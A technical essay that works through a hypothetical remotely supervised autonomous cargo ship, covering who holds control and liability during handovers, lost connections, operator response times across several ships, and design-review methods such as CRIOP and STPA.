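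If the operator falls ill, the centre supervisor would probably want to help, but a strict reading of the principles does not allow it. The supervisor has never held responsibility for this operation and so cannot take it back from the navigation system, whereas the master has held it and could. The designers can solve this by adding the supervisor to the chain of responsibility before departure. The master offers control to the supervisor, who offers it to the operator and can then reclaim it if the operator falls ill. The supervisor also has to be qualified to steer the ship.

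A change of watch raises a similar problem. The operator who offered control in the fairway goes home while the ship is on the open coast, and the next operator has never held control. To follow the principles, the first operator could take control back and offer it to the second, who would then offer it to the navigation system again. That adds three handovers, and the system might refuse the last offer. It would be simpler to transfer the right to take back control at the change of watch and record the transfer in the log. Myhre and colleagues do not discuss this option, but only one operator would have that right at any time, along with the master and anyone else higher in the chain.

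The operator who takes over may be in another country. Ross Macfarlane explains in Ocean Oculus that a centre may lack permission to control a certain type of vessel in the waters ahead, and would then have to hand over responsibility to a centre that has it. If the second centre refuses, or its operator does not answer, the first should keep responsibility and stop the ship before it enters those waters.

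The principles work less well if the operator collapses while steering, because the navigation system may not take control without an offer, even if it could easily stop the ship. Inagaki and Sheridan used probability theory to examine transfers of authority that the machine initiates, and there is a good case for allowing one here. Designers can allow this without breaking the principles if the operator makes a standing offer before departure. The navigation system then stops the ship and holds its position if the operator shows no sign of activity for a set time. If the wind is too strong for the ship to hold its position, the system refuses the offer and the ship stays at its berth.

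### A lost connection

On the open coast, the navigation system already has control and keeps it if the connection is lost. Myhre and colleagues require every driver to be ready to deal with emergencies without relying on outside help. This rule fits a lost data connection well, although they do not discuss that case. The ship continues or goes to a waiting area, and the supplier remains liable for the steering. The centre supervisor still has to telephone the coastguard, since responsibility for steering does not include every other duty on board.

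The operator can no longer take back control of the ship. If the navigation system heads for a sandbank, the operator still has the formal right to intervene but cannot use it. It would be unfair to blame the operator for the grounding, and under the principles nobody would, because responsibility stayed with the software. The MASS Code is harsher on the master, who is responsible at all times but would be equally unable to intervene.

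The worst time for the connection to fail is during a handover. Suppose it fails a second after the operator presses the button to take control. If the request never reached the ship, the navigation system is still steering. If the request arrived but the ship's reply was lost, the system has stopped steering and the operator cannot steer either. The operator sees the same frozen screen in both cases. A message confirming the reply would not solve the problem, because that message could be lost too.

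One solution is to lend control to the operator for a few seconds at a time. The navigation system lets the operator steer only while signals keep arriving from the centre. After ten seconds without a signal, the standing offer takes effect and the system takes over. The operator's console locks itself eight seconds after sending the last signal that the ship acknowledged, so the operator and the system are never both in control. However, nobody may be steering for a short time, during which a ship making 4 knots in harbour moves about two metres per second.

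The designers should separately test the case where the connection works but the operator is absent. The console keeps sending signals whether or not anyone is sitting at it, so the ship also needs evidence that a person is there. Train drivers have long had to press a pedal or button at intervals for the same reason.

### Whether the manufacturer should answer

The strongest argument for making manufacturers liable is that they set the limits within which their software accepts control. If the supplier of a navigation system set the visibility limit too low, it would be liable for a resulting collision in fog, and the operator would not have to answer for the supplier's decision.

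Myhre and colleagues concede that their proposal conflicts with an existing convention, under which a responsible person must be able to control the vehicle at all times. They expect it to require changes to national law, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, or both. Changing a road treaty would not change who is answerable for the invented ship, since maritime law assigns that responsibility to the master and the owner. The last column of the voyage table is therefore partly a proposal, and an accountability diagram for a real ship has to show who is liable today.

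The owner and the supplier could come closer to the proposal by signing a contract in which the supplier agrees to reimburse the owner for accidents that happen while its software has control. An injured fisherman could still claim against the owner. Insurance might have a similar effect without such a contract. Neil Salter, who chairs the special interest group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, suggests in Ocean Oculus that insurers might try to recover their payments from the writers of the algorithms. The insurers would presumably have to prove that the algorithm was at fault, whereas under the proposal it would be enough that the digital driver caused the harm.

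Manufacturers may respond to liability by setting overly cautious limits on when their software will steer. The software would then steer on clear days and leave fog, gales and crowded channels to the operator, who would have less practice but full responsibility in the worst conditions. The owner can limit this by agreeing in the contract on the conditions in which the software must steer, and by checking the log for days when it did not take control but other ships sailed without trouble.

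Under the proposal, manufacturers may not pass their liability to anyone else, but Myhre and colleagues admit that redefining who counts as the manufacturer might still shift it. They argue that a specific party would remain liable, but this is less reassuring if that party is a small subsidiary with no money. Whoever draws the accountability diagram should therefore name the company, and the owner should find out whether that company has insurance.

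### Full responsibility and shared control

Myhre and colleagues reject "partial responsibility" and hold that, at any moment, a driver has either full responsibility for control or none. This makes it clear who has to act, but it fits the invented ship's sharper turns badly, because the navigation system proposes them and the operator must confirm them. If the ship hits a yacht after such a turn, making only the supplier answer for it gives the operator little reason to check proposals carefully, while making only the operator answer for it gives the supplier little reason to improve them. For semi-automated operations like this one, Myhre and colleagues note only that somebody will need to define who is responsible.

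*Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* treats responsibility on board and responsibility in the remote control centre as separate parameters, so a description of a ship can assign some responsibility to each. This describes a confirmed turn more accurately, but the operator cannot tell from it who should steer when a ferry appears.

Responsibility can also be shared in an emergency. Myhre and colleagues want the current driver to be able to handle an emergency alone, while the MASS Code calls for human operators to be able to take over when an emergency alarm goes off. The invented ship can satisfy both. If the engine room catches fire on the open coast, the navigation system keeps the ship clear of traffic and starts the extinguishers, and the operator takes control if the connection allows it. But the designers cannot leave out the automatic extinguishers just because an operator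 will be watching.

Full responsibility could even discourage an operator from helping. Suppose the navigation system turns the ship towards a sandbank and the operator notices 20 seconds before it would run aground. At 12 knots, the ship is then about 120 metres away and will probably run aground even if the operator takes control. Taking control would also make the operator fully responsible, whereas doing nothing would leave the supplier responsible. The manufacturer's liability for "any action" that its software causes should still cover the turn that put the ship in danger, but an operator with 20 seconds to decide may not want to rely on that.

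The designers can avoid most of these difficulties by applying the all-or-nothing rule to control but not to accountability. The responsibility diagram shows one holder of control at each moment. For the sharper turns, the navigation system holds control because it has to slow the ship if the operator does not respond. The accountability diagram can have several lines for the same turn. The supplier answers for proposing the turn, and the operator answers for confirming it if the screen showed enough to judge it. In the sandbank case, the supplier answers for the turn towards the sandbank, and the operator answers only for what a competent person could have done in the last 120 metres.

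## Checking that the responsible person has time to act

A handover log can record that the remote operator took control at 10:42, but not whether 10:42 was early enough. For every duty to take over, the designers therefore need to compare the time the automation can manage without help with the time the operator needs before being able to help.

### The timing test

Rødseth and Wennersberg define a time for each side of this comparison. The minimum deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need an operator. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time an operator needs to understand the situation and take safe control. The automation may stay in control only while:

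T_DL > T_MR

The test compares the shortest warning the system might give with the longest time the operator might take to respond. Suppose a system usually notices trouble ten minutes ahead but sometimes only three, and its operator usually responds in one minute but sometimes takes five. This arrangement fails the test because the operator may need five minutes and have only three, even though the usual times leave nine minutes to spare.

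The deadline and the operator's response time also change during a voyage. Fog shortens the deadline because the system recognises other ships later, and a fire on another ship makes the operator slower to respond. Passing the test at the design stage is therefore not enough. A system on the ship has to keep estimating the deadline, and somebody ashore has to know how quickly the operator can respond at that moment.

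### Operating domains and fallback states

Rødseth and Wennersberg arrange the conditions a ship may meet in nested domains. The largest is the operational envelope, which allows for human control as well as automation. The operational design domain lies inside it and, as in the car industry, where the term comes from, covers the conditions in which the automation can work. If the system alerts the operator only when the ship leaves this domain, the operator must act immediately and may be too busy to do so. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore add a smaller "constrained autonomy domain", in which the automation can control the ship safely and alert the operator early enough to respond.

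Each domain has its own mode of cooperation. On the invented ship, they might look like this:

| Conditions | Example | Mode | Who is in control | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the constrained autonomy domain | Clear day; the system recognises ships at 6 nautical miles | Constrained autonomous | Navigation system | The deadline exceeds the response time |
| Outside that domain, but inside the operational design domain | Mist; the system recognises ships at 3 miles | Operator assisted | Operator, while the system steers | The deadline is unknown, so the response time must be zero |
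| Outside the operational design domain, but inside the envelope | Fog too thick for the system | Operator exclusive | Operator | Both times are zero |
| Outside the envelope | The same fog, with no connection to shore | Fallback state | Nobody ashore; the system follows a set plan | The test no longer applies |

A response time of zero means that the operator must already be watching when the need arises. In the operator-assisted mode, Rødseth and Wennersberg still let operators leave the controls for short periods if they judge it safe. That may be reasonable with one ship in open water, but not with three, because mist over the whole coast would take all three out of the constrained autonomy domain at once. Each would then need the operator's continuous attention. One person can look after several ships only while nearly all of them are in the constrained autonomous mode.

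Changing modes is a normal part of the voyage, and a handover to the automation involves an offer and an acceptance of control. The risk in a fallback state must be tolerable, but the state need not be the safest possible. Whether the risk is tolerable depends on where the ship is.

A fixed safety response can be badly wrong for the circumstances. In March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was sailing off the Norwegian coast in a storm, with 1,373 people aboard, when its generators shut down because of low lubricating oil. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) reports that the shutdown was apparently automatic, to protect the engines, and that the crew had no chance to postpone it until the ship reached sheltered water. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the engineers restarted the generators.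 This explanation is provisional because Porathe relied on an interim accident report and press coverage. The invented ship would be in a worse position after such a shutdown, because it has no engineers aboard.

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe suggests choosing the fallback according to the surroundings. A ship that loses its connection in mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 miles, might carry on for a while. In the English Channel, it might leave the traffic lane, stop, and broadcast a recorded radio message. The message would also warn nearby vessels, which nobody on the invented ship originally had a duty to do.

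Some ships have no adequate fallback. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remotely controlled inland vessels and concluded that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse if there is no reliable fallback for a total loss of connection. The diagram for such a vessel cannot show somebody ashore as responsible for regaining control.

### Two ships meeting head-on

Suppose the invented ship meets another ship head-on off the open coast, and both are making 12 knots. They close at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. If the ship has to start turning when they are 2 miles apart, the time available is:

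time available = (recognition distance − 2 miles) / 0.4 miles a minute

If the navigation system recognises the other ship at 6 miles, there are 4 miles to spare, which take 10 minutes to close. As long as the system detects that the nearest 6 miles are clear, it can guarantee that no ship of this speed will require an operator for at least 10 minutes.

| Recognition distance | Time before the turn must start | Remote operator who needs 4 minutes | Sleeping crew who need 20 minutes |
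|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 2.5 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| 6 miles | 10 minutes | In time | Too late |
| 10 miles | 20 minutes | In time | No margin, so the test fails |
| 12 miles | 25 minutes | In time | In time |

The last column is for a different kind of ship, where the crew sleep while the automation keeps watch and nobody ashore is on call. Rødseth and Wennersberg use 20 minutes as an example of how long such a crew might need, and think the automation could look that far ahead on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. The radar must detect an echo beyond 10 miles, and the system must also work out that the echo is another ship and that the two may collide.

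The designers should calculate the available time using the fastest ship they expect theirs to meet. Against a ferry making 20 knots, recognition at 6 miles leaves 7.5 minutes instead of 10. In mist, with recognition at 3 miles, the invented ship would have to slow to below 3 knots to give an operator more than four minutes, and many cargo ships steer poorly at that speed. It would be better for an operator to watch the ship continuously until the mist clears.

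The operator's time also starts with the alert, which may come some time after recognition. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) describes a Japanese simulator in which the system raises an alert if another ship is due to pass too close in less than 12 minutes. For a ship straight ahead, "too close" means within about 0.7 miles. Two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots are 4.8 miles apart when they are 12 minutes from collision, so the operator has seven minutes before the turn must start. If the invented ship used the same threshold, it would lose three of the ten minutes its sensors had gained. An earlier alert would recover them, but the operator would get more alerts about ships that later turn away by themselves.

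### Three ships calling at once

So far the operator has had only one ship to deal with. Now suppose all three ships raise an alert at the same moment. Each has 10 minutes before it must start turning, and the operator needs 4 minutes for each.

| Ship | Operator turns to it | Operator has safe control | Turn must start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | In time |
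| B | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | In time |
| C | 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | Two minutes late |

The operator works as quickly on ship C as on ship A, but the response time for ship C is 12 minutes because it includes the wait for the operator. If n ships may call at once and each needs t minutes, the designers have to use n × t as the maximum response time. Ship C's diagram still names a qualified operator with the authority to take over, but unless the designers write the 12 minutes on it, nobody can see that the operator cannot act in time.

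Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the operator can give ship A an instruction and leave it after four minutes. An operator who stays with ship A until the other vessel has passed will be busy for about 15 minutes and will not have control of ship B until the 19th minute. In that case, the operator can cover only one of the three ships.

The operator would reach ship C in time if its alert came just over two minutes after the others. But one bank of fog can affect all three ships at once, so the designers should not treat the alerts as independent events.

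A second operator solves the problem if one is free. Suppose the supervisor takes two minutes to find a colleague, who needs another four minutes to take control of ship C. The colleague is ready after six minutes, with four to spare. The diagram then needs an arrow from the colleague to ship C.

*Assumptions Regarding the Envisioned MASS* (Kondo, 2026), from the Japanese MEGURI 2040 project, assumes a stricter version of this arrangement. When one ship in a monitored group needs remote control, the group's current operators stay with it and a different team immediately takes over the rest. The conditions in which each ship may sail also narrow as the group grows. For example, a ship that may have one other vessel nearby when monitored alone may have none nearby when it belongs to a group of three or four. Kondo has not yet given figures for "nearby". The designers of the invented ship could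 use the timing calculation to set them, since fewer nearby vessels mean fewer alerts.

It is also unclear how many extra operators a centre for remotely controlled road vehicles needs when one vehicle requires a takeover. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of such vehicles, repeats this question from earlier research. The answer could be as many as one for each of the other vehicles.

### How long operators take

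The four minutes in these examples are an assumption. Published figures range from seconds to many minutes, partly because they measure different things.

The shortest takeover times come from research on cars. Rødseth and Wennersberg cite driving experiments in which seven seconds may have been enough to take over safely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such research, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A driver is already in the car and can see the road, whereas a remote operator may first have to remember which ship needs attention, where it is and how quickly it turns.

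Rødseth and Wennersberg think that less than a minute is "very likely" to be enough for operators ashore. This is their estimate, based partly on the car experiments. Porathe asks whether the time is "six seconds or six minutes" and considers minutes more likely for someone who has been busy with another vessel. That is also a judgement, but it applies better to the operator of the invented ship.

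Measurements of takeover time on vessels are scarce. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. Designers who allow an operator less time than that would need strong evidence that their ship is easier to take over.

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 qualified masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running by itself until the call comes. The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced masters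 did not report shorter times.

These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console does not have to make. But a master finds an officer on the bridge who can explain what is happening, while an operator ashore may have only the screen. The survey could therefore overstate or understate the time needed in a remote operations centre.

The test uses the longest response time, so the spread matters more than the average. In their most stressful calls, the masters recalled taking 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available, which suggests a margin of five minutes. However, a master who needs 10 minutes would fail the test even if the navigation system recognised the other ship at 6 miles.

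### The effect of more ships and less time

An operator may also take control in time but then do the wrong thing. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulator with 32 participants, some navigators and some video gamers. The participants monitored one vessel or three, for 5 or 30 minutes, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Only some had a decision support system. Each participant handled one event that the automation detected and one that they had to notice themselves.

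Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. The length of the monitoring period affected boredom but had little effect on performance, though 30 minutes is much shorter than a normal watch. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the experiment is better evidence that extra ships and short deadlines worsen performance than the masters' recollections are. It does not establish a safe number of ships, and even the longer time limit was one minute, compared with the four minutes assumed for the invented ship.

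Results from Japan are less discouraging, but they concern watching more than acting. In *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, Murai (2026) had captains monitor replays of four vessels while sensors tracked their eyes and heartbeat. Where the captains looked depended on how congested the water was, while their mental workload remained stable. Because they could not steer the vessels in a replay, the study cannot show what happens when two of the four need help. Kato had 16 deck officers practise remote collision avoidance in pairs in a simulator, then rate which skills the work requires. That study is therefore more useful for planning training than for setting a response time.

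Accidents on crewed ships suggest that having too little to do can be as dangerous as having too much. Kaci and Sharma (2026), in *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, coded 569 decision points from 30 groundings and found two main patterns. In "passive navigation", a lone watchkeeper relied on the automation and failed to make critical decisions. In "overloaded navigation", busy people communicated badly and made decisions too late. The operator of the invented ship could face both in one shift, with three quiet ships in the morning and three alerts in the afternoon. However, Kaci and Sharma did not compare the groundings with voyages that ended safely, so their study cannot show how much either pattern increases the risk.

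SINTEF reports that one chief engineer in a remote operations centre oversees three ships that operate without one aboard. The Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's *Shepherding the fleet* (2026) describes how the ship manager Massterly built up to this kind of work in stages. It received approval for one vessel in July 2025, expanded to two per operator in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. Increasing the number gradually is sensible for navigation too, but success in overseeing engines is weak evidence that one person can handle collision avoidance for three ships.

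### Alerts and displays that save time

When several ships need the operator at once, the simplest improvement is to sort the alerts by deadline. Suppose ship A must turn within 10 minutes, ship B within 5 and ship C within 14, and the operator again needs four minutes for each. If the operator takes them in alphabetical order, ship B is under safe control after eight minutes, three minutes late. If the operator takes B first, then A, then C, they are under control after 4, 8 and 12 minutes, all in time. The display therefore needs to show the time remaining for each ship, because the alerts may not arrive in order of deadline.

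Porathe proposes a countdown as part of a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", which opens automatically when an alarm sounds. The display shows what is happening, what the automation is set to do about it, and how the operator can choose something else. Porathe designed it for decisions 1 to 10 minutes ahead and would leave anything more urgent to the automation. But the system has to diagnose the problem correctly to select the right information, and a wrong diagnosis would delay the operator. The 2021 proposal was based on desk research, without interviews or trials with operators, and the 2023 version is also a concept.

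Existing alarms give some reason for caution. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, masters rated the bridge's alarms and messages effective in 18 of their 37 most stressful calls, partly effective in 8 and ineffective in 11. They rated the officer's handover effective in 27. A person can say that the other ship has not answered the radio and seems to be drifting, which may not fit any standard alarm. For the invented ship, the centre supervisor could give this kind of briefing to a colleague taking over, but only if the supervisor has been following the ship.

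The best test of a decision aid so far is the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, in which people performed worse without decision support. There is much less evidence for particular screen designs. *Foundation models on the bridge* reports five trials in which operators supervised a small vessel from ashore while thinking aloud. They wanted short text, hazards marked directly on the camera picture, and a permanent indication of who had control. The trials did not compare response times with another display, so they don't show whether these features make operators faster. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a display that would adjust its explanations to the operator's mental state to make takeovers faster and safer, but it is still a proposal.

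Another approach is to give the operator more time. The same vessel carried a system for unusual hazards, such as a burning boat or a flag indicating divers. After an alert, an AI model uses the camera picture to choose a cautious short path from a numbered set, or keeps the vessel where it is, until the operator takes over. In 68% of 40 harbour scenes, the best model chose a move that most human judges considered acceptable. Always staying put would have been acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always going to starboard in 50%. In ten scenes with a fire, the model moved a simulated vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute.

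These were 2025 models, and stronger ones have since appeared. In the trials on the water, the model took about 30 seconds to choose, and a person had to trigger the alert. That delay is half of the longer time limit in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, though it would matter little to an operator with ten minutes. The vessel was also moving very slowly in harbour, so the results do not show that such a system could give the operator of a cargo ship travelling at 12 knots more time to act.

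The automation could also adapt to the operator by using what Porathe calls "operator readiness levels", which indicate how much warning a person needs at each point in a shift. When the operator of the invented ship starts dealing with ship A, the centre could raise the response time for the other two from four minutes to eight. If ship B can then look only seven minutes ahead, it no longer passes the test, and before anything goes wrong the supervisor has to find it another operator.

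The designers can replace the assumed four minutes with measured times by interrupting their operators in a simulator at unexpected moments, sometimes with alerts from one ship and sometimes from all three. They should time each operator until the ship is safely under control, not just until the operator acknowledges the alert. The test should use the slowest times, even if the average is much better. If one operator needs 11 minutes to reach the third ship, the owner has to provide another operator or restrict the ships to conditions in which they can give more than 11 minutes' warning.

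## Using the diagrams in design review and approval

The owner of the invented ship may decide that one operator can watch three ships only in clear weather, but nobody outside the project can check that decision until the designers write it into the concept of operations. The responsibility diagram is useful at that point and at several others in the life of the ship:

| Stage | What the designers do with the diagram | Example on the invented ship |
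|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Name who performs and who supervises each function | One operator supervises navigation on three ships |
| Hazard analysis | Ask what happens if an actor does nothing or acts late | The supervisor does not telephone the coastguard |
| Control-room design | Give people the information and controls that their duties need | The supervisor gets a telephone that works when the ship's connection is down |
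| Approval | Compare the duties with the rules, the staffing and the contracts | The flag state checks who can take over two of the ships at night |
| Later changes | Check the affected links before the change takes effect | A software update makes false alarms more common |

### From the first plans to approval

Moving a duty costs little before the ship is built. *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships* (Hoem, 2022) describes the milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry for a canal in Trondheim, Norway, whose designers planned to start with a safety operator on board. Moving the operator ashore later might require automatic fire detection and sprinklers, which would be expensive to add to a finished ferry.

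Norway's maritime authority has a set process for approving ships that sail with little or no crew. The designers submit a concept of operations, a safety concept, a risk analysis and a "gap analysis" that lists where the ship deviates from existing rules. For each deviation, they must show that the ship is as safe as one that follows the rule, and a third party must verify their solution.

Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control*, carried out a gap analysis for a planned 25-passenger ferry in the town of Florø. They went through the regulations paragraph by paragraph to find gaps, which designers can close by changing the design, finding an alternative, adding a compensating measure or applying for an exemption. Where necessary, they also noted who has to deal with a gap during design and during operation. These notes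 are a good source of links for a responsibility diagram. For example, a crew would normally help a passenger who falls ill, but on the Florø ferry that duty belongs to a safety supervisor ashore, who can reach the ferry in a dedicated boat within minutes. The diagram then also needs to show who keeps the boat fuelled and ready.

The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned a more detailed method, the risk assessment tool RBAT. As Rajabally and Wylie explain in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, analysts divide a voyage into phases, operations, functions and single control actions. For each action, they record whether a human or a machine performs it, which of them supervises it, and whether each is on board or ashore. They then consider how the action could go wrong and how bad the result would be. They rate how well other safeguards would prevent harm instead of estimating a likelihood,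 because there is so little data on how often such systems fail. The designers could copy much of the first step from their diagram, but they should keep the actors' names.

Rajabally and Wylie compare guidance that four classification societies published between 2017 and 2021, some of which may since have changed. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) rates a function by the consequences of its failure and by how people supervise it. It assumes that remote supervision raises the risk, and that supervising only periodically or on demand raises it further. DNV calls for a separate analysis of human factors, while Bureau Veritas leaves the flag administration to decide how much risk is acceptable. A surveyor could use the responsibility diagram to test the designers' answers. If they say the invented ship is supervised continuously, the surveyor can count the operator's ships and ask how the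 operator can supervise this one continuously.

Traditionally, a supplier had to show that a system was safe to operate, and the user had to operate it safely. Rajabally and Wylie think autonomy blurs this division. On the invented ship, the supplier's classifier determines how many false alarms occur, and the owner's staffing determines whether anyone has time to check them. A flag state could therefore ask both companies to sign the same diagram.

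### Changes after approval

A diagram can become wrong even if none of its arrows change. With the classifier at its sensitive setting, the operator of the invented ship already spends 24 minutes an hour on false alarms. Suppose an update that helps the cameras detect kayaks also doubles the false alarms, to eight an hour from each ship. At two minutes each, the alarms from three ships would take up 48 minutes an hour. The diagram would still assign the operator the same duties, but the operator would no longer have time for them.

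The designers should therefore write the important figures beside the arrows, such as the number of ships, the alarms per hour and the response time. A change in one of these figures, such as the addition of a fourth ship, calls for a review. So does a new operator, a new maintenance contractor or a vacant supervisor's post on the night shift.

Somebody also needs the authority to hold back an update or a new roster until the designers have done the review. The designated person ashore is a better choice than the supplier, which has a commercial interest in delivering the update. If an urgent security fix cannot wait, the centre can install it and give each operator fewer ships until the review is complete.

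### Walking through a scenario with CRIOP

Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis (CRIOP) comes from the control rooms of the Norwegian oil and gas industry. In its scenario analysis, future operators, designers and engineers go through a possible emergency one event at a time. They draw the events on a chart that shows what each actor does and when. At each event, they ask how the operator finds out about it, what the screen shows, and what the operator could misunderstand and would want to do. They end with a list of weak points and a plan that assigns somebody to follow up each action.

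Hoem adapted the scenario analysis for autonomous ships and tried it on a prototype of the milliAmpere2's control centre. The twelve participants in the two-hour online workshop included mariners, engineers, interaction designers and people with control-room experience. In the scenario, a partly submerged log floats in the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator, who can take manual control.

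The participants found many weak points in this short sequence. Nobody had listed the situations in which the operator must intervene immediately or decided what training the operator needed. Messages appeared in the lower left corner of the screen, where an operator could overlook them. It was also unclear what would happen after the ferry dropped anchor, including who would collect the passengers.

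A responsibility diagram could easily miss the badly placed message. It would look complete because it would show the operator, the duty to take over and the notification as a resource. CRIOP is better at finding such problems because people have to imagine using the screen. However, the workshop covered only one operator and one ferry, so it could not reveal whether an operator would have too many duties across three ships. Designers can check for this by combining the ships' diagrams. Hoem recommends that later analyses include fleets and teamwork.

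The participants also concluded that the concept of operations did not address the remote operator's responsibilities. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the document assumed a safety operator on board and deliberately left out the control centre. The unanswered question about the anchor is better evidence. No remote operators took part in the workshop, since none had qualified yet, and four of the twelve participants were on the system's design and engineering team.

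### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson introduced, starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every component works. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a hierarchy of controllers, with commands running down and feedback running up. On the invented ship, the owner would be above the master, who would be above the remote operator, with the navigation system below them and the rudder and engine at the bottom. For every command, the analysts consider what would happen if a controller:

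- does not give it;
- gives it when it is unsafe;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

For example, the remote operator may need to slow the ship for a ferry. The operator could be busy and never give the command, slow the wrong ship, act when the ferry is already too close, or speed up again before it has passed. Finally, the analysts look for what might cause each of these errors, such as a delayed camera picture.

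In *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, Park and Kim (2025) studied ships that can still operate with one system outside its design limits. They identified 31 unsafe control actions and 92 scenarios in which these could lead to a loss, although six scenarios repeat others word for word. One unsafe action is a failure to send emergency signals when the ship cannot manoeuvre. The ship could then drift into a busy traffic lane without warning, or a tug could arrive late. This failure is close to the missing warning on the invented ship, and Park and Kim found it without listing anybody's duties. But they attribute it to the ship, so designers would still have to decide which person or company ensures that the signal works.

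Another item on the list is a ship that does not switch to remote control after losing communication. A ship would need a second connection to make that switch. Designers would probably notice this if they had to draw the operator's ability to act, as in an A2CR diagram.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, combined STPA with a scheme for classifying human error. For remotely controlled ships that still have a small crew, they found 27 unsafe control actions and 42 possible causes. Three appeared most often as causes of the high-risk actions: an operator in poor physical or mental condition, a physical failure of the operator's interface or malicious damage to it, and unclear or unfair allocation of tasks. The third is a reason to draw responsibilities carefully. However, Zhang and colleagues relied on the judgement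 of five academic experts and did not count causes in real accidents.

STPA can also miss whatever the analysts leave out of the hierarchy. Hoem describes an earlier STPA study of two city ferries that excluded the control centre and did not address who was responsible for the passengers' safety. The three methods therefore work best together:

| | Responsibility diagram | CRIOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
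| Main question | Who has each duty? | Can the operator handle this situation? | Which commands could make the ship unsafe? |
| Problems it is good at finding | Duties without an owner; people with too many duties | Poor displays and alarms; missing procedures | Commands that are missing, wrong or badly timed |
| Problems it can miss | Information that arrives but is hard to use | Problems outside the chosen scenarios | Which person or company has to answer |

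The designers could start with the diagram, use its actors to build the STPA hierarchy, and then examine the most worrying commands in a CRIOP workshop. They should update the diagram with whatever they learn.

### An ore carrier with an empty bridge

In June 2026, four partners announced a study of a bridge that a crew could leave empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the study concerns a 325,000-tonne Polaris Shipping ore carrier. Unlike the invented ship, this one would have officers on board who could return to the bridge.

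The partners have divided the study clearly among themselves, but they have not announced how people would share responsibility on the ship:

| What the partners have announced | What a reviewer would still have to ask |
|---|---|
| The bridge will be empty only in defined conditions | Who decides that the conditions apply, and may an officer refuse to leave? |
| Polaris will supply figures from real operations, including crew response times | Were the officers already on the bridge, or asleep in their cabins? |
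| Avikus, which makes the navigation software, will define how its system operates | Who holds the watch while the bridge is empty? |
| The shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify changes to the ship | How will an alarm reach an officer elsewhere on board, and who comes if that officer does not respond? |
| ABS will review safety and compliance independently | Will ABS also certify the ship, and who will check its conclusions? |

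The most important of these questions is who holds the watch. If it is an officer asleep in a cabin, that officer has a duty to keep a lookout but cannot do so. If the software keeps the lookout, the diagram needs to show a person or company accountable for it. The master remains on board and in command, but someone also has to be accountable for the decision to rely on the software in those conditions.

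Polaris's chief operating officer, DoHoon Kim, wants to "quantitatively define the boundary between human and automated operations". That is a sensible aim, and the figures would let a reviewer carry out the timing test. But crews now keep watch on the bridge, so Polaris probably has few records of how long officers take to respond when a machine wakes them. A loaded ore carrier also turns slowly, so the two miles allowed for the invented ship's turn may not be enough.

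Independence also needs attention. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* (2026) describes HD Hyundai Heavy Industries as the parent company of Avikus, so the shipbuilder may be reluctant to criticise Avikus's software. ABS is both a partner in the study and its reviewer. Its early involvement lets the designers correct problems while changes are still cheap, but a flag state may want another body to verify the result.

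Avikus expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. If so, other shipowners will probably copy what the partners decide about the watch, which is a good reason to publish the division of duties along with the technical requirements.

### A reviewer's checklist for a lost connection

At 02:10, the invented ship is off the open coast at 12 knots when its connection to shore fails. The navigation system has control. A fishing boat is three miles ahead, moving slowly across the ship's path. The operator has two other ships to watch, and the centre supervisor has the duty of telephoning the coastguard. A reviewer could work through the designers' plan as follows:

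| Question | Sign of failure | Result on the invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| How do people ashore learn of the problem? | The last picture stays on the screen and looks normal | Pass: an alarm sounds after ten seconds |
| Who has control at each moment? | Two names, or none, at any moment | Pass: the navigation system has control throughout |
| Can people still carry out their duties? | A duty needs equipment that the same fault has disabled | Fail: the centre's telephones use the same provider as the ship |
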